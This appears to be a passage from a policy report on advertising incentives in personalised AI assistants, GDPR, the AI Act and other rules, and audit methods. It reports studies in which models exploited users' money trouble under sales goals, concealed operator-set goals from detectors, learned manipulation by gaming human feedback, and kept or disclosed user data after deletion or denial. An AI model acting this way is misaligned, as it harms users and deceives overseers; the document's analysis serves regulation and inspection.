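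Ads are also becoming more like assistants. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad talk to an agent sponsored by the business, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. The user chooses to start the conversation and can see who is paying, but the sponsor's agent can still respond to whatever the user reveals, as the models did in Jiang and colleagues' test.

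### What could limit commercial influence

Subscriptions give a company income that doesn't depend on advertisers, but the company can still run ads or take commissions. ChatGPT, for example, shows ads to free users and to subscribers on Go, its cheapest paid plan. A subscription business also needs people to renew, so it still has a reason to train its assistant on their approval.

OpenAI argues that advertising helps pay for free access, which benefits people who can't afford a subscription. That benefit is real, but funding access this way means that people with the least money see the most advertising. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the open models exploited money trouble more than any other weakness.

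Separating advertising from recommendation has better experimental support. In the book experiment, putting sponsored products first without changing their descriptions had little effect, but using the model to persuade people to choose them more than doubled the share who chose one. An ad beside an answer should therefore do less harm than a sales pitch within it, provided that the model writing the answer is never given the sales goal.

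A sponsor could influence which questions an assistant asks, and so bias its recommendations even if it ranks the options honestly. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated an assistant that asked a shopper one question about their preferences. A separate model then chose between two products without knowing which was sponsored. When the question drew attention to the sponsored product's advantage and left out its rival's, the model chose the sponsored product 30 percentage points more often. A milder commercial instruction had no clear effect. An assistant helping a traveller choose a hotel might similarly ask whether they want breakfast, which the sponsoring hotel includes, but not whether they want a quiet room.

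Disclosure seems to protect users less than its supporters hope. In the book experiment, the share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but that difference could be due to chance. Users can tell from a label which book is sponsored, but not that the chatbot has unfairly criticized the others. Wei and colleagues' participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive after learning about the sensors, but there was no clear drop in how far their opinions moved. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or boredom could explain the lower ratings.

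A duty of loyalty would restrict what the company may do instead of relying on the user to resist persuasion. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some companies holding personal data should owe their users duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors also owe duties to shareholders, and that a company that earns its money from targeted advertising can't easily be loyal to both shareholders and users. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later proposed in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) that companies should not use data or design products in ways that conflict with the interests of the people who trust them.

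A loyal assistant could still take the traveller's tiredness into account, for example by shortening the list of hotels, or by reserving a room with free cancellation and offering to compare prices in the morning. It could even accept a commission, if the payment never changed its advice. But it is hard to decide what is in the traveller's interest, because some people would happily pay $30 more to avoid comparing hotels at night, while others would be annoyed the next day that they had.

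A company or inspector could test an assistant's loyalty by giving it the same requests with and without commissions, much as Jiang and colleagues did with sales goals. An outsider who sees only the conversations would find this harder. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that recognised exploitative sales replies with 83% accuracy. But when the operator had told the model to hide its goal, the detectors could barely tell whether the sales pitch came from the operator or from the model alone. Training the detectors on examples of hidden goals helped considerably, though less when the model hid its goal in a way that the examples didn't cover.

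## Privacy law, manipulation rules and independent inspection

Laws on data protection, consumer rights and AI already restrict much of what a personalised assistant can do, though most were written before such assistants existed. Suppose a woman in Berlin installs an assistant that records her screen, keeps a written profile of her, and sometimes buys things it predicts she will need. Its recordings include an invitation to a friend's wedding and her appointment at a fertility clinic.

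### What EU data protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that this includes opinions and assessments, so a proposition in the user's profile is personal data even if it is only a guess. The invitation is also the friend's personal data.

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, for example by predicting their preferences or behaviour. An assistant's written profile of a user and its prediction of her next action both fit this definition. Profiling is legal, but the company must tell her about it and can't collect more data, or keep it longer, than the purpose of the profiling requires.

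The company also has to state that purpose when it collects the data, and can normally reuse the data only in ways compatible with it. Compatibility depends on how closely the new use relates to the original purpose, the setting in which the data was collected, how sensitive the data is, and how the new use could affect her. Using the clinic appointment to move a meeting serves the purpose for which she connected her calendar, but using it to advertise vitamins doesn't. The test resembles contextual integrity, except that the company writes the purposes itself. There are limits on how broad they can be, and in 2013 European regulators gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is too vague.

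Each use also needs one of six legal bases. The three that matter most here are consent, necessity for a contract with the user, and legitimate interests. The last requires the company to weigh its interests against those of the people affected.

| Use | Most plausible basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a meeting when she asks | Contract | Covers only what the service can't work without |
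| Keeping a profile for unrequested suggestions | Consent | She must be free to refuse and to change her mind |
| Choosing ads from the profile | Consent | The same |
| Training a general model on her chats | Legitimate interests | The friend's interests count too |

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a company can rely on a contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to it, and that Meta couldn't justify personalised advertising as a legitimate interest without users' consent. A company offering a proactive assistant has a better case than a social network for calling personalisation indispensable, because its users asked for a service that predicts what they need. But that argument doesn't cover a user's friend whose data the assistant also processes, because the friend has no contract with the company.

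The same judgment could cause more trouble for screen recorders. The GDPR bans processing data that reveals a person's health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, unless that person has given explicit consent or another exception applies. The Court held that the ban applies even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A screenshot is a very good example of such a set. The woman can give explicit consent to the recording of her own clinic appointment, but not on behalf of a friend who writes to her about depression.

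If the processing is likely to create a high risk, the company must carry out an impact assessment before starting. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and safeguards. If the remaining risk is high, the company must consult the regulator. Regulators' guidance treats continuous monitoring, sensitive data and new technology as warning signs, so this assistant would almost certainly need an assessment, though the company wouldn't have to publish it.

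A further rule restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Suggesting a film is far below this threshold. Buying a dress creates a contract, but the woman asked the assistant to shop for her, so clearly asking for her explicit consent should satisfy the rule. The rule would matter more if someone else received her profile. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision in its own right when lenders relied heavily on it. The rule could also apply to a company that sold insurers a prediction of her health.

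She can ask for a copy of her data and have it corrected or erased. These rights probably extend to a model trained only on her data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, concluded in a 2024 opinion that a model designed to provide information about the people in its training data can't count as anonymous. A personal LongNAP appears to fit that description, because it is built to predict one person's behaviour. If it does, erasing the notes but keeping the model would not satisfy a request for erasure.

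Regulators have begun to apply these rules to assistants with memories. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million, partly because the company had not identified a valid legal basis for processing personal data.

These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data and simplify the rules on AI training, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. An early draft also dropped a planned change to the rule on automated decisions, a move the campaign network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The campaign group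 noyb was far more critical of the October agreement, writing in *AI* that it creates "massive loopholes for AI". The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing rules continue to apply.

### Who is responsible when the data stays at home

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. A processor, such as a cloud provider, follows the controller's instructions and has fewer duties.

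| Set-up | Likely controller |
|---|---|
| Free software on her own PC, for private use | The woman, but the household exemption covers her |
| The same software, used for her freelance work | The woman, with the usual duties |
| A company's assistant on the company's servers | The company |
| A company's assistant that runs only on her PC | Unclear |
| An assistant on her employer's laptop | The employer, and the supplier if it uses the data for its own purposes |

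The GDPR's household exemption covers purely personal activity. Without it, anyone with an address book would be a data controller. The Court of Justice interprets the exemption narrowly, and in *Ryneš* (2014) refused to apply it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. A user's record of messages from friends is closer to ordinary private correspondence, so the exemption would probably cover it as long as the user kept it private and didn't use it for work. The exemption doesn't cover companies that process data on the user's behalf.

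It is hard to tell whether a company is a controller when the software it sells never sends data back to it. In *Jehovah's Witnesses* (2018), the Court held that an organisation can be a controller without having access to the data, if it organises and encourages the collection. A regulator could argue that a company does this when it decides what the recorder captures, how long the recorder keeps the images and what it infers from them. The company could reply that it only sells a tool, like the maker of a diary. If the company is right, local processing protects the friend from a data breach at the company but leaves them with nobody to send a deletion request to.

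### Why an employee's consent is weak

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. The European Data Protection Board considers valid consent unlikely when an employer asks for it, because employees may fear for their jobs if they refuse. When Meta launched its recording programme, it didn't give its American employees the choice to consent or refuse. An equivalent programme in the EU or UK would need a legal basis and potentially explicit consent, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers*. A signed consent form would probably not be enough.

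An employer would more plausibly rely on legitimate interests. It would then have to show that it couldn't get what it needed in a less intrusive way, which is hard when it could pay volunteers to record the same tasks. In Germany, the works council, which represents the staff, also has a say over any technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance.

France's regulator applied these principles to screen recording in December 2024, when it fined a property company €40,000 for using software that measured employees' periods of inactivity and took regular screenshots of their computers. The company had no valid legal basis for the monitoring and had not done an impact assessment. The same reasoning would apply to an AI assistant that produced such a record for a manager.

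### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Four conditions must all hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
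3. The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

An assistant that deliberately waits until a traveller is too tired to compare hotel prices could meet the first three conditions. But overpaying by $30 once is hardly significant harm. The Act's introductory text includes harm that accumulates, so overpaying by $30 every week might count, though an inspector who looked at only one booking would miss it.

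The third condition requires evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe that for a single traveller, but an experiment can show the effect on a group. In one experiment, a persuasive chatbot more than doubled the share of people choosing sponsored books. Such evidence should be relevant because the Act covers distortion of a group's behaviour as well as an individual's. Steering people towards free or inexpensive e-books would still not meet the Act's harm test.

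The manipulation rules can apply even if a company did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour, as long as its system has that effect. The European Commission recognised in its February 2025 guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback. Williams and colleagues found this behaviour in models trained on simulated users' ratings.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it has the same tests of distortion and significant harm. Pushing a customer in severe poverty to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund might qualify. The ban doesn't list exhaustion or heartbreak, although a profile built from what appears on someone's screen could reveal both.

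The 2026 amendment to the Act left these bans in place but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Digital Policy Alert notes that these dates also apply to the duty to tell people when a high-risk system makes or supports decisions about them. Most consumer assistants aren't high-risk, but an assistant that an employer used to evaluate staff, or to assign tasks according to their behaviour, would be.

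### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

A planned EU law would cover smaller harms. The European Commission announced the proposal on 11 November 2026 in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the law would apply 12 months after entering into force.

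The proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, even if they cause no significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread violations. A 2005 directive already bans misleading and aggressive sales practices, and an assistant that hides a sales commission may be breaking it.

The proposal is weaker on personal profiles than this general ban suggests. It would stop sellers from using sensitive data to target ads and from targeting minors through profiling. It would also ban harmful personalised prices for minors and vulnerable people, but only if the seller knew "with reasonable certainty" that the customer was in one of these groups. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article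 on advertising omits it.

The definition of vulnerability would include a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A delayed train probably isn't grave enough. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation, and that companies can infer exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble from people's behaviour. She also objects that companies could mostly satisfy the rules on addictive features, including some AI interactions, by letting users turn them off. The Commission decided against having these features off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models.

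The proposal has separate rules for assistants that buy things. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, users would have to choose before first use whether to approve every contract, only certain contracts, or none. The middle option could depend on a maximum price, and users could change their choice at any time. Before asking for approval, the assistant would have to give the price and the seller's identity. A price limit fits the interruption rule well, but it would not stop an assistant from recommending a poor hotel just below the limit. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, consider it too early to judge whether the proposal gives consumers enough protection from AI agents and personalised prices.

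### The United States and the United Kingdom

If the woman lived in the United States, her rights would depend on her state, because there is no general federal privacy law. California gives residents the right to see, correct and delete the data that larger businesses hold about them. Its law counts inferences that a business uses to build a profile as personal information, and a 2024 amendment made clear that AI systems can contain personal information. Unlike most state privacy laws, California's also protects employees.

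From 1 January 2027, California's rules on automated decisions will require businesses to give notice, an explanation on request and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. The rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about jobs, pay, credit, housing, education or health care. They don't cover an assistant that picks a dress or ranks ads by predicted interest, but they would cover an employer that used software to set pay from screen recordings. Separately, a business that systematically observes its workers and uses software to infer their performance or behaviour must carry out a risk assessment.

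Federal consumer protection law fills some of the gaps. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over charges that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. A company could face a similar case if it promised to delete an assistant's memory but the assistant kept repeating information from it.

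The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made significant automated decisions easier to justify unless they rely on sensitive data. People must still be able to contest these decisions and have a human review them. In January 2026 the UK's data protection regulator published a report on AI agents, which A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* describes as the first by any such regulator. The regulator's concerns include transparency, human oversight, excessive data collection and "purpose creep", according to Gillham and Luo (2026).

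The report sets out what the ICO calls its "early thoughts" and isn't formal guidance. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, promised that it would monitor agents through 2026 and work with developers to clarify what the law requires. The agents it gives as examples pay for goods and book flights (ICO, 2026). The regulator also planned to consult on new guidance about automated decisions later in the year, according to the law firm Howes Percival.

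OpenAI didn't explain in its documentation why Chronicle was initially unavailable in the EU, the UK and Switzerland, so Chronicle's absence isn't evidence that it would have broken the law there.

### Why a blank account is a poor test

To enforce any of these rules, somebody has to find out what an assistant does. Testers usually question a model that has no memory of any user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared answers from such models with those that 800 Americans, half of them ChatGPT users and half Gemini users, got by pasting the same questions into their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models without memory suggested Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in people's own accounts.

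Memory may not explain the whole difference, because a chat app also adds its own instructions and settings. But simulated chat histories affected GPT-4o mini's answers even without the app. On 23% of 514 exam questions, the model gave at least one answer with a history that it had never given in ten attempts without one. Both models are now old, but newer assistants remember much more about their users.

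The assistant's behavior also changes as its memory grows. In Mireshghallah and colleagues' test, GPT-5 leaked almost nothing after one task but far more after 40, so an inspector who tried only one task would have missed most of the leakage.

An inspection that samples users at random can miss harms that affect only a few people. If 2% of users receive manipulative advice, as in one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, a random sample of 50 users has only a 64% chance of including at least one affected person. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 150 users. An inspector would still have to recognise the advice as part of a pattern rather than a single mistake.

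On-device processing makes some inspection easier, because an inspector can install the software, invent a user and watch everything the software does, including what it sends over the network. But there is no central record of what happens to real users, which also limited what Shao and colleagues could learn from their study of Coco.

### What each kind of inspection can find

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
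|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | The effect of changing one personal detail, failed deletion, data leaving the device | How common a harm is among real people |
| Donated data | What the system stored about real people | Anything the company leaves out of the export |
| Logs that users can read | False entries and the stated reasons for an action | Patterns across users, and what the weights contain |
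| Regulator access | Hidden instructions, training goals, sales contracts | Data that never left the user's machine |

Simulated users give an inspector the most control, because the inspector can make two accounts identical except for one detail, such as whether the user is short of money. This method also needs no cooperation from the company. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) used it in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, installing ten popular AI browser assistants and recording their network traffic. Nine of the ten generated their answers on remote servers. One, Merlin, sent the contents of web forms, including a social security number typed into a page of the US tax authority's website. It also sent users' questions to Google Analytics.

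Vekaria and colleagues then browsed as an invented user, revealing clues about the user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests, and checked whether the assistants' later answers reflected them. Four assistants profiled the user on all five attributes. Two showed no strong sign of profiling, but this is weaker evidence than a positive result, because a company can store a profile without using it in the answers a tester sees. Network traffic shows what data left the browser and where it went, but not what the server did with it.

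Jarin and colleagues had to question the assistants themselves. Their invented users mentioned 83 attributes during ordinary tasks, without asking for anything to be remembered. After the researchers deleted the chats but left the memory on, ChatGPT still had 67 of the attributes and Claude had 26. When users pasted in text that happened to contain a word such as "remember", the number of attributes kept rose from 33 to 54 for Copilot and from 26 to 39 for Claude. A forwarded email containing the word could therefore add to a user's profile without the user intending it.

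An assistant's answers can also depend on how an inspector words the question. Copilot denied having one user's date of birth when asked directly, then revealed it in response to a differently worded request. A single denial is therefore poor evidence that an assistant no longer has a piece of information.

The audit took about 400 hours of running time over two months and covered only two invented people on free accounts. Grok's defences against bots kept it out of the study, so the measures companies use against abusive bots also keep out inspectors. Perplexity and Meta AI dropped their long-term memory during the study, which shows that an audit of this kind can be out of date before it is published.

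Invented people may also differ from real ones, so simulations can exaggerate personalisation as well as miss it. In Wang and colleagues' test, giving the model a written profile of an invented user produced even more varied recommendations than real accounts did. Wang and colleagues want companies to give researchers anonymised or realistic synthetic profiles to help them calibrate such tests.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied data from real people rather than invented ones. Eighty regular ChatGPT users used their right of access to download their histories and donated them to the researchers. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories, only 4% of which followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. About 28% of the memories contained personal data, and 7% contained data in the GDPR's sensitive categories, most often about health. More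 than half the participants had at least one sensitive memory, although OpenAI's policy was not to store such information unless the user asked.

These percentages are approximate. A language model labelled the memories, and its labels matched human ones only 74% of the time on a sample of 100. The researchers also identified requests to save a memory by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed requests phrased differently. But even after a large correction, most of the memories would still be ones ChatGPT saved without being asked. The data are weaker evidence about ChatGPT's current memory, which works differently.

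An export may omit information the company holds about a user. In their audit, Jarin and colleagues found that direct questions revealed more attributes than the memory pages showed. They recommend that companies disclose everything about a user that can influence later answers. A memory page isn't a formal response to an access request, so the gap doesn't prove that a company broke the GDPR. An inspector could test this by making a formal request for the same account and comparing the response with the memory page.

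Readable logs let users check an assistant without sharing their data with anyone. With a General User Model, the woman could trace a false entry about an investment to the fraudulent email behind it. But she can't see how the assistant treats other customers, so she can't tell that it recommends more expensive hotels to people who are tired. The developer also chooses what the logs record, and the recorded reasons for a model's behaviour may not be the ones that determined it.

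Regulators can obtain information that an assistant's conversations don't reveal. EU data protection authorities can demand information from a company and inspect its equipment, and the FTC can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, asking how they make money from users' attention and what they do with users' conversations. A regulator could also read an operator's hidden sales instructions, which Jiang and colleagues' detectors had to infer from conversations. But regulators are slow, and they have to know what to ask for.

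### Inspecting without collecting everything

Giving inspectors more evidence usually reduces users' privacy. Requiring companies to keep raw recordings for a year would help inspectors explain a harmful suggestion, but it would also remove the protection Chronicle's users got from having recordings deleted after six hours. Similarly, users who donate their histories also hand over their friends' messages.

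For some questions, an inspector needs only a count. A technique called randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed for surveys in 1965, can produce one without revealing much about anybody. Suppose an inspector wants to know how many users' assistants recommended a sponsored product after detecting money trouble. Each device checks its own log, then tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth. On tails it tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. If the true share is p, the expected share of "yes" reports is:

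0.5 × p + 0.25

If 26% of devices report "yes", the estimate of p is 2%. A "yes" from the woman's laptop would reveal little, because it would raise the probability that she was affected only from 2% to about 6%. This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 10,000 devices, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, almost as large as the estimate. With 100,000 devices, it falls to about 0.5 percentage points.

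The inspector also has to trust the software that does the counting. If the company writes it, an independent expert should be able to check the code and confirm that the same code runs on users' machines. The method can count only what someone has already defined, so finding a new kind of harm still requires a person to read real conversations, with the participants' permission.
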